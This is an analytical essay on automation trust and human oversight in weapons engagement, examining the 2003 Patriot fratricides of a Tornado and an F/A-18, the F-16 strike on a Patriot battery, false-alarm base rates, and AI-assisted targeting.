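# Automation trust in weapons engagement: from the Patriot fratricides of 2003 to AI-assisted targeting

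## How an engagement decision is shared between crew and machine

Armed forces use software to help them decide what to shoot at. An air defense computer sorts the objects on its radar into aircraft and missiles, and newer targeting programs sort people, vehicles and buildings into likely targets and the rest. A person usually keeps the authority to fire, or at least to stop the machine from firing. In March and April 2003, US crews of the Patriot, a ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. The computer had classified the first as an enemy missile. In the second case it displayed a false missile track, and the interceptor launched against that track hit a US Navy fighter. Since 2023 journalists have described people in the wars in Gaza and Iran approving targets that software proposed, with little time to check them. These cases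 raise the question of whether the pace of war leads armed forces to hand over decisions before anyone has shown how often the machine is wrong in the conditions at hand. Answering it requires knowing who does what in an engagement, which includes both the decision to fire on a particular object or person and the firing itself.

### The engagement sequence

According to the U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defense, units watch the sky, then detect an object, track and identify it, judge what it threatens and which weapon to use against it, engage it, and assess the result. Detection means only that a sensor has picked up something of possible military interest. Tracking records the object's successive positions, and the crew sees the resulting "track" as a symbol on a screen.

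Classification is the judgment of what an object is, such as a fighter aircraft or a cruise missile, and identification is the judgment of whose it is. The Army's manual treats classification as part of identification, but the difference matters. An object correctly classified as a fighter aircraft could still be friendly or hostile. An object wrongly classified as a ballistic missile can be assumed hostile without anyone checking, since nobody expects a friendly ballistic missile to be falling toward the battery.

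The crew then decides whether to shoot. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes that they add outside information and context to what the radar shows and apply the rules of engagement (the orders that state when a unit may fire). An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives rough times for these steps. Detection takes about 20 seconds. The officer in charge then needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the threat, and choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20. That makes 50 to 100 seconds before launch, against flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile of the period and six to seven for another. These figures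 are reliable only as orders of magnitude, but they show that human judgment is limited to the verification and identification step, which lasts a minute at most.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

The Patriot has two engagement modes, and they divide the work as follows.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detect, track | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
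| Classify | Computer | Computer |
| Identify | Computer or crew, depending on a separate setting; the crew can add outside information | The same, if time allows |
| Decide | The system holds fire unless a person authorizes the shot | The system fires unless a person stops it |
| Fire | Launch follows the crew's command | Launch needs no command |
| Abort | Crew can abort the missile in flight | Crew can abort the missile in flight |

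The machine classifies targets in both semi-automatic and automatic modes. On paper, the modes differ only in whether the operator or the machine makes the engagement decision and launches the missile. As a result, if a confused operator freezes, no missile is fired in semi-automatic mode, but the machine launches one in automatic mode.

The Patriot's two modes correspond fairly well to levels five and six of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces in a primer for air defenders. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto. Although these levels are adjacent, the paper treats the switch between the Patriot's modes as "trading" control, meaning that the computer takes over a job that had been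 the operator's.

The automatic mode is also mostly all-or-none, according to Hawley, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. The Patriot's designers adapted that logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, where the chance of misclassifying a track is considerably greater.

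Military writers distinguish a person *in the loop*, who makes each decision, from a person *on the loop*, who monitors the machine and may intervene. The U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses different terms. As Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explained in July 2026, "semi-autonomous" roughly matches in the loop, and "operator-supervised autonomous" is closest to on the loop. A plain autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once someone activates it.

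These labels depend on how people use a weapon as well as on its hardware. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius, a drone that can fly an entire attack by itself but that, according to the company's chief executive in 2023, still waits for an operator's final call. Conversely, Hawley concluded from the Patriot that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

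### What an unanswered IFF query proves

Identification relies heavily on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio set queries an aircraft and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically returns the expected code. A correct reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy should not have the code. The lack of a correct reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, the set that sent the query may be faulty, or the aircraft may be an airliner without military codes.

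Army equipment has long reflected this asymmetry. *FM 44-46*, the Army's manual for teams who fire the portable Stinger anti-aircraft missile, lists the sounds a gunner may hear after querying an aircraft. One tone means a positive friend. If the first query brings no correct reply, the set automatically tries a less demanding mode, and a reply there produces a second tone, for a possible friend. A wrong reply or none at all produces a string of short beeps, which means "unknown", and no tone identifies an enemy. If the gunner hears nothing, the gunner's own IFF equipment is faulty or disconnected.

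According to Bertuccelli, Patriot crews who get no transponder reply can check the track's flight history or turn to other sources, such as airborne radar aircraft, if those are working. These checks delay the decision by seconds. The problem is worse when the computer mislabels an aircraft as a missile. Missiles carry no transponders, so the crew expects no reply, and the one test that might have exposed the mistake seems to confirm it.

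### Seconds in the air, hours on the ground

In air defense, the attacker determines how much time the crew has to decide. Hawley, no enthusiast for automation, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to make each decision, and that many missiles arriving at once could overwhelm a crew that tried. The Department of Defense applied the same reasoning in the 2012 version of its directive, which let supervised autonomous weapons select and engage targets other than people to defend manned bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks.

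That justification seldom applies to ground targets. A building doesn't move, so the people planning a strike on it often have hours to compare images, find out who uses it now, or ask a second analyst. Exceptions include a mobile launcher about to drive off and, in a hypothetical from Just Security, a tank formation that scatters in the 20 minutes between its detection and the arrival of a drone swarm. But for most fixed targets, the attacking side sets the tempo by choosing how many to strike in a day, and a commander can gain time for checking by striking fewer.

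In AI-assisted targeting, the machine also enters at a different point. Software finds, ranks or proposes targets, and a person is supposed to check each one before an attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of US military cadets and civilians, notes that the United States has used such decision support in its war against Iran to get information to commanders faster. The attack itself may use an ordinary bomb, dropped on a person's order. Definitions based on autonomy in the weapon would not cover such an attack, even if software had done most of the target selection.

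### Trust and its failures

In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, and it may not match their trust. For example, a crew with a minute to act may rely on a label it half doubts because it has nothing better.

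Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can actually do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. For weapons crews, it is useful to define overtrust as relying on a machine more than its reliability in the current conditions warrants. Lee and See also call for "specificity", meaning trust in a particular function or mode rather than in the system as a whole. For example, a crew could be right to trust a radar's tracking but not its classification.

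In a 1997 paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and its common cause is frequent false alarms. *Abuse* is the decision by designers or managers to automate a task without regard for the people who must supervise it. Lee and See give civilian examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In air defense, disuse could let a real missile through.

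Automation bias, a narrower concept than over-trust, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having it. Hawley and colleagues, drawing on work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, describe it as a loss of attention to sources that contradict the machine. It takes experiments to determine how large the effect is, and in whom.

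Operators can lose vigilance whatever they believe about the machine. The same primer cites research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Designers often make operators keep a log to counter this, but it helps less than one might hope because people can fill it in without thinking about the entries. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described a Patriot crew's shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

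A system's good record contributes to both problems. Operators who have seen a system be right a thousand times have good reason to check it less, and Hawley and colleagues cite a study in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed.

### How many alarms are false

Whether trust is calibrated depends on a number that crews rarely see: of all the objects the machine flags, how many are not targets? Three quantities determine it. The base rate *b* is the share of real targets among everything the system examines. The hit rate *h* is the share of real targets it flags. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless objects it flags by mistake. Then

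$$\text{share of alarms that are false} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + hb}$$

Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, so that *b* is 1 percent. It catches 90 percent of the real targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other objects. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 52 percent of its alarms are wrong. If 2,000 of the 10,000 objects are real targets, the same system raises 1,800 correct alarms and 80 false ones, and only about 4 percent of its alarms are wrong. A crew that learned to trust the system in the second setting would trust it far too much in the first. A claim that a system is "90 percent accurate" is therefore nearly useless unless we know which of these quantities it refers to.

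The same arithmetic applies to an unanswered IFF query. If friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy ones, even a small rate of transponder failure can mean that most aircraft that don't reply are friendly.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before an alarm, but the system then misses more real targets. Parasuraman and Riley trace many nuisance alarms to a failure to consider the base rate when setting this threshold. There is a serious argument for tolerating false alarms in missile defense. Bertuccelli put the possible deaths from a missed missile in the thousands and those from a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft at fewer than ten. On those figures, a commander might accept many wrong alarms for each right one. The argument weakens quickly when the missile carries a small conventional warhead or when very few missiles are coming.

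Human review is supposed to remove the remaining false alarms, but it lowers their share only if the reviewer is more likely to reject a false alarm than a real one. Of the 189 alarms from the first setting, 52 percent are false. That share stays the same whether a reviewer approves them all or rejects one in ten at random, because random rejection removes real and false alarms in equal proportion. If the reviewer instead has other information and uses it to reject 80 percent of the false alarms while keeping 90 percent of the real ones, about 20 false alarms and 81 real ones remain, and the false share falls to a fifth.

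A person who merely confirms the machine's output adds no information, so treating the approval as a second opinion counts the machine twice. Extra time helps little if the reviewer spends it looking at the same label on the same screen. An independent check needs evidence that the classification did not use. For an aircraft track, this could be its flight history or a call to the air controllers. For a building, it could be a recent photograph and someone who knows what the building is used for.

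## The three Patriot incidents of March and April 2003

### The Tornado

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in the first days of the Iraq war had no easy way to call the air controllers. Its battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The crew had about a minute to decide how to respond to the aircraft's symbol on its screen.

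These details come from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the findings of the Royal Air Force (RAF) Board of Inquiry. The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile hit it at 02:48 local time on 23 March, which was 23:48 on 22 March in universal time, so accounts give both dates. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly.

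The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The system's computer identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. As ZG710 descended toward its base, its profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The screen showed an anti-radiation missile flying directly at the battery. An IFF query got no reply, and the crew fired. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defense, and the Board found that the crew had followed them.

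*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares the actions of the aircraft and the battery. On its approximate timeline, the battery detected the Tornado when it re-entered Kuwaiti airspace, but the computer classified it as a missile only when it descended. According to the Board, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had held their fire.

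In the Tornado's case, the battery sent an IFF query, and the Board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented the aircraft from being classified as a missile. This differs from a common description of the Patriot, given in a May 2003 press report on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White*, that the system does not look for an IFF reply from a track it has identified as a missile. Because the missing reply had helped to produce the missile classification, it was not separate evidence that the classification was right.

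One of the eight contributory factors the Board named was the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. They were very broad because they covered the many different missiles of this kind available worldwide. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of the Patriot, told The Register (*Patriot missile*, 2004) that the only anti-radiation missile in the theater was the HARM, which American aircraft carried. If he was right, the base rate of hostile anti-radiation missiles was close to zero, and nearly every such alarm was bound to be false.

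The rules of engagement and the crews' training were also factors. The Board judged that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft from being misclassified and attacked. The crew was fully trained, but in a doctrine of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, and its training had concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, when any aircraft over Iraq was almost by definition American or British. That is a fair question about the rules, but it would not have helped the crew, which believed it was shooting at a missile.

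Because its communications equipment was missing, the crew had no voice or data links to headquarters and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Board considered that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The lack of links may also have contributed to the battery's difficulty in getting the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all Coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded.

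The Board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before engine start, and an RAF missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft reported no problem. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during the mission. It ruled out external damage and the possibility that the navigator had switched the set off. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, which the cockpit might not have displayed. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but a crew would use them only if it knew that its IFF had failed, and the Board called the instructions on the subject misleading. A power failure also complicates the point about Mode 1, because the missing codes made no difference if the whole set was disabled.

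The last factor was airspace planning. ZG710 flew the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but the planners who wrote them had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the reach of their missiles. The air campaign came under a headquarters in Saudi Arabia, and the Patriots under one in Kuwait. In July 2003 Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported on an Army briefing that rated electronic identification as having "low reliability" and urged more use of "procedural" means. The Tornado had followed its procedures, but they could protect it only if the battery knew them and could match the track to them.

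The American conclusion was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command, the headquarters for the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Its investigators found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline. On the same day, the British defense minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and his statement (Caplin, 2004) listed the classification criteria and the rules of engagement along with the transponder. The two governments agreed on what had happened and that the crew had obeyed its rules, but the British account left the Army much more to fix.

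Postol was not satisfied with either version. He noted that a HARM flies at about twice the speed of sound, roughly 2,000 feet per second, so it would be at least 120,000 feet away a minute before impact. The Tornado, at about 800 feet per second, would have been less than half as far away. He asked how software could confuse the two. The Board's answer, that the criteria were very broad, explains this only in general terms. Postol also inferred from the British summary, which does not mention the battery's data recorder, that the recorder was not running. If he is right, the account of what the operators saw depends on their own statements.

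### The F-16

A day later, an American F-16 pilot received a signal that a radar was targeting him, took the source for an enemy missile system and launched a HARM at it. The missile hit a US Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter traveling with the battery, recalled in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that his whole field of vision turned white and that everyone thought Iraqi mortars were firing at them. Nobody was hurt.

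The F-16 incident very probably happened on 24 March, though accounts disagree. The earliest and most direct evidence is a Central Command spokesman's statement, quoted by the Associated Press on Tuesday 25 March, which placed it on Monday. CBS News gives 25 March, but also puts the incident nine days before 2 April, which makes it the 24th. The confusion may come from the two dates given for the Tornado incident. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a mirror copy of a December 2004 story, has the F-16 firing "two days later", counting from 22 March. The Register also wrote "two days later" but dated the Tornado incident to 23 March, which moves the F-16 incident to the 25th.

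The accounts also differ on the damage. The spokesman said the missile had damaged the battery's radar, and most later accounts agree. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile...* reports that the HARM destroyed it. "Damaged" is the safer word unless a better source supports "destroyed".

It is unclear how the Patriot's computer classified the F-16. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed, without naming a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. Riggs, who was there, mentioned mortars only to say that people mistakenly thought mortars had hit them, and the story may have grown out of that mistake. The better accounts establish only that the radar was tracking an American jet and that its pilot treated the warning in his cockpit as proof of an enemy. Trench Art quotes the air-war historian Benjamin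 Lambeth's judgment that many allied pilots feared the Patriot more than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before another missile was fired. According to Hawley, who led the Army's later study of operator vigilance, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready status, a step whose name did not suggest firing.

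Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* with another F/A-18 when two Patriot missiles hit his aircraft near Karbala in central Iraq. Central Command dates the loss to 2 April. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974*, an entry that users can edit, puts it at 00:45 local time on 3 April, which was still 2 April in universal time.

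Central Command took 20 months to publish a summary of its investigation, and the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the fullest account of it. One battery identified the Navy jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also detected what it took to be a missile and decided that it and the unit it was defending were the target. Because the two batteries agreed, everyone involved became "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same hostile missile. According to the Post, the command post then ordered the launch of two interceptors. Central Command did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

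Riggs (2004) had reported a version of these events ten months earlier in *Blue On Blue*. He had left the forward unit, Echo Battery, before the shootdown and relied on unnamed Army sources. His account matches the official one on the order of events and adds what the screens showed. Echo's soldiers had seen false missile tracks for weeks and struggled to tell them from real ones. This track did not look like any of the false ones. Its symbol meant that several batteries were tracking it, and the display gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The radars also clearly showed friendly aircraft in the region.

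The official account and Hawley's differ on what the command post ordered. According to Central Command's summary, quoted by NBC News Clone, the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and soldiers violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command post, the tactical director, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready would fire. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Riggs's sources had described the same mechanism in 2004, saying that the order to bring the launchers up "cocked the gun" for an automated launch.

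So the machine fired after a person removed the last barrier to firing without meaning to authorize a shot. Automatic mode does not appear in the press accounts of Central Command's summary, so this part of the account relies on Hawley and on Riggs's sources. Hawley is the stronger source because his team read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people in the Patriot community.

### Was there a missile track, or only an aircraft?

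There was no Iraqi missile, but accounts differ on whether the computer mislabeled White's aircraft or displayed a track for an object that did not exist. According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley calls the track false and writes that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars. NBC News Clone's *Widow of Navy pilot sues over missile error* describes a report the Army gave to White's family, whose account falls between these two, with the aircraft apparently mixed up with one of the Patriot's frequent "false tracks".

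Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, a set of slides, proposed a mechanism that would account for all three descriptions. A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return. Suppose two Patriot radars in the same operating mode are tracking one aircraft. A pulse from one bounces off the aircraft and reaches the other slightly after that radar's own echo, and the receiving radar treats it as a second, more distant object. If the extra delay is $\tau$ and $c$ is the speed of light, the false object appears farther away by

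$$\Delta r = \frac{c\,\tau}{2}$$

A delay of a tenth of a millisecond adds 15 kilometers to the aircraft's apparent distance. Because the radar is looking upward, the aircraft also appears higher than it is. As the aircraft moves, this false target, or "ghost," moves too, and for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between the radars, its height, speed and rate of descent match those of a short-range ballistic missile. Postol presented this as an outsider's hypothesis, based on estimated battery positions.

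If he was right, the agreement between the two batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. They used the same kind of radar and software, and each could have helped create the other's ghost. Even without interference, two identical systems tracking the same aircraft are likely to make the same mistake.

The distinction also affects what the crew could have found out. Riggs's sources said that an operator could have called up the track's "amplification data", which would show whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the interceptors launched before anyone checked. That check would expose a mislabeled aircraft but might not expose a ghost whose apparent speed matched a missile's. The best evidence that the data would have helped comes from Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo. According to Riggs's sources, the track of White's wingman changed on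 Alpha's screen from unknown to ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers had more time because the battery was farther back, and they waited to examine the flight data. The wingman returned safely to the carrier.

The missiles in White's shootdown were PAC-3s, which destroy a target by colliding with it, whereas the older PAC-2 that hit the Tornado was designed to explode nearby. A PAC-3 switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. Hawley infers that the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that was not there and locked on to the F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". Postol, however, told MIT Technology Review, in *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), that the interceptors should have searched only a limited area, and that in both shootdowns they changed course significantly to reach the jets. He took this as evidence of a fault in the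 homing system as well as in the classification.

Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain it had engaged an F/A-18. Riggs's sources support this view, saying that the radar displays showed the missile target destroyed and that the crews were euphoric. The same sources said that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which makes a firm reconstruction nearly impossible.

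### The reprimand

According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry found there had been enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop it. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do, under commanders who encouraged them to believe in the system.

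The short time available supports Hawley's view. Navy officials told White's father that his son radioed when he saw the two launches, and that the missiles destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds. In that time the director would have had to notice a launch he had not meant to order, find evidence against a track that two batteries had confirmed, and get an abort command to the battery. Alpha's officers rejected a similar track, but they could do so before launching and, unlike Echo's crew, had no reason to think an incoming missile was about to hit them.

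The case against the director is stronger on the order itself, because Central Command found that soldiers had broken the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status. But some of the blame belongs to whoever made standby the safeguard while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, since an officer could then start an engagement by using the word "ready" in its ordinary sense.

The recommendation does not seem to have led to punishment. When Central Command released its summary in December 2004, a spokeswoman, Captain Kelly Frushour, said "no disciplinary action was warranted". General John Abizaid, the command's head, had asked for a review of the findings, but Frushour did not know its outcome. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told the Post he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

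### Two of eleven, or three of twelve

After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defense, and Hawley writes that they did not fire again during the campaign. Sources give two different rates for how often the units had fired on their own side.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by US units, of which nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, were fratricides. CBS News counted 12 engagements, "three of them with our own planes", or 25 percent, because it included the F-16. Two of 11 is the right figure, since no Patriot fired on the F-16; the battery's radar tracked the jet, and the jet fired on the battery. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004)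 also lists the F-16 as a third incident, separate from the two fratricides.

The denominator is uncertain. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, credited the Patriot with eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth, so the rate could be two of ten. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a Military.com article that draws on Riggs's reporting, says logs of the air battle show a battery firing at a nonexistent target some 12 hours before the Tornado loss. If Hawley's 11 engagements leave out that launch, three of 12 were mistakes, which is again 25 percent but for a reason unrelated to the F-16.

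Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the rate of friendly fire precisely. If each had the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, two in 11 would be compatible with any true rate from about 2 to 52 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The 18 and 25 percent figures differ because they use different definitions, and neither would reliably predict the rate in the next war.

The error rate looks very different with other denominators. According to the Army's statement, coalition air forces flew more than 41,000 sorties, so the chance of a Patriot shooting down a friendly aircraft was about one in 20,000 per flight. That figure matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly, but a crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know what share of such symbols are false. Even two of 11 greatly understates that share, because it counts only the alarms that ended in a launch. Riggs reported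 hundreds of false missile tracks, while Central Command counted 17 Iraqi missiles fired at Kuwait. Assuming 200 false tracks and 17 real ones, about 92 percent of the missile symbols would have been false.

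## Why the Patriot's errors were not caught

When the Army fielded the Patriot in January 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. By 2003, crews relied on that mode against ballistic missiles, and their instructors taught them to trust the system. Most of what is publicly known about the intervening years comes from Hawley, who studied the Patriot before it entered service and led the Army's review after the shootdowns. He is well informed, but he had also warned the Army in advance, so his account deserves the most weight where others confirm it.

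### How automatic mode became normal

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard. In that older system, a person gave approval and the computer then fought most of the battle. This was reasonable in a nuclear war, when a commander would accept almost any risk of error. The Patriot received the same logic because it was available and because the Army could imagine Cold War situations that called for it.

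Some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to fight. Hawley's studies, between the late 1970s and 1984, suggested that it should not be the normal mode against ordinary aircraft. He considered the engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it handled clear cases well and ambiguous ones unreliably. The crew was supposed to sort out the ambiguous cases, but automatic mode left them little chance to do so.

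Ballistic missiles leave a person too little time to make every decision. From 1988 the Army upgraded the Patriot to engage short-range ones, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scuds. No friendly aircraft was shot down, but Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses, in which the system misjudged a track in automatic mode and endangered a friendly aircraft. The Army, he writes, left the war "very full of itself" about the Patriot. It then shortened operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers, which made them less able to notice mistakes while the Army was relying more on the machine.

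In 1992 Hawley was working on automated command systems at Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air defense school. He told the people who developed the Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, and "got nowhere". He wrote the argument up in a paper but did not publish it, and moved to other work. After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

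That claim is hard to check. The version that Hawley and colleagues published in 2005 cites research from as late as 2004, so it is not the 1992 text. Its warnings are also general. People who supervise a reliable machine, whether an autopilot or a missile battery, stop checking it, lose the skill to take over and notice trouble late. A reader could have learned that Patriot crews would probably miss an error, but not that the system would misidentify a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley and his colleagues also did not oppose automation, since they considered modern air defense too complex to conduct without it.

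### What testers found and crews never heard

More specific warnings came from the Army's operational tests, in which soldiers use a weapon in conditions close to those in the field. Hawley reports that a series of these tests showed the Patriot's automatic logic misclassifying tracks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, citing the defense analyst Paul Scharre, writes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that testers had identified the error behind the Tornado's loss, in which the system mistook an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

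Developers looked for technical fixes, such as ways to recognize an aircraft that does not answer a query, but their software upgrades did not fully stop the Patriot from mistaking aircraft for missiles. Operators' courses, tactics manuals and unit procedures did not cover the problem, and crews went on believing that the system would not make this mistake.

Part of the reason the Patriot's errors were not caught is that the Army expected operators to make up for known classification errors, but Hawley found that no test had checked whether they could. When a test did show crews struggling, officials tended to call it an isolated training issue that units could fix later, which units mostly never did.

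The Army's rules also treated equipment faults and training faults differently. When a test exposed a hardware or software fault, the program manager had to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator tracked it. Other commands were responsible for training, and the evaluator could tell them about a problem but believed he had no authority to demand a plan, or even a reply. Hawley saw this happen with a test in 2006. The same gap probably explains why the findings of the 1990s went unaddressed, though this is an inference.

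Army specialists in human performance, Hawley's own profession, assessed each new version of the Patriot much as they had assessed the first, by looking at controls and symbols and handing out questionnaires. Hawley reviewed 20 years of their documents and found no discussion of whether operators could still supervise such a highly automated system.

### The Army Research Laboratory's explanation

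In 2004 General Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army had reached a point where such shootdowns were almost inevitable. Boards of inquiry had already examined the incidents, and he did not want another review of them. The laboratory's team also watched crews train. It called the work the Patriot Vigilance project and briefed Vane in October.

Hawley and his team begin their causal chain with "undisciplined automation". Designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, with little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could perform them, or how reliable the machine and crew would be together. Unacknowledged classification faults made this worse, as did what the Army's board of inquiry called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". The result was a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

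Training reinforced the culture. Crews practiced set drills, and the Army judged them ready for combat if they performed the drills well. The board of inquiry thought the Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Personnel managers also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the two most important posts, the battery and battalion control stations. The result was automation bias, which Hawley believes was in place before the first missile was launched in 2003.

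Independent investigations confirm that Patriot operators were trained to trust the system. The RAF Board of Inquiry described the same doctrine, though without the words "without question". The Defense Science Board (2005) likewise found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software".

The link between training and the two fatal launches is less certain. Hawley's team reasoned backward from those two events, but every American Patriot crew in the war had much the same machine, drills and culture, including Alpha Battery, whose officers held fire on the wingman's track. The team's account makes it understandable that some crew would make such a mistake, but we cannot use it to determine which crew would, or whether a better-trained crew would have fired as well.

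### One loss in 20,500 sorties

The chance of a mistake somewhere also depended on how many friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board reported that in 30 days the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas the Patriots were defending. That is more than 4,000 sorties per missile. The two shootdowns amount to one friendly loss per 20,500 sorties and 18 percent of the 11 American engagements.

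The formula for false alarms given earlier connects these figures, if a "flag" means a launch and each sortie counts as one harmless object. The false-alarm rate *f* is 2 in 41,000, or about 0.005 percent. The hit rate *h* is 1, because the Patriots engaged all nine missiles. The base rate *b* is 9 in 41,009, or about 0.02 percent. Then

$$\frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b)+hb}=\frac{2/41{,}009}{2/41{,}009+9/41{,}009}=\frac{2}{11}\approx 18\%$$

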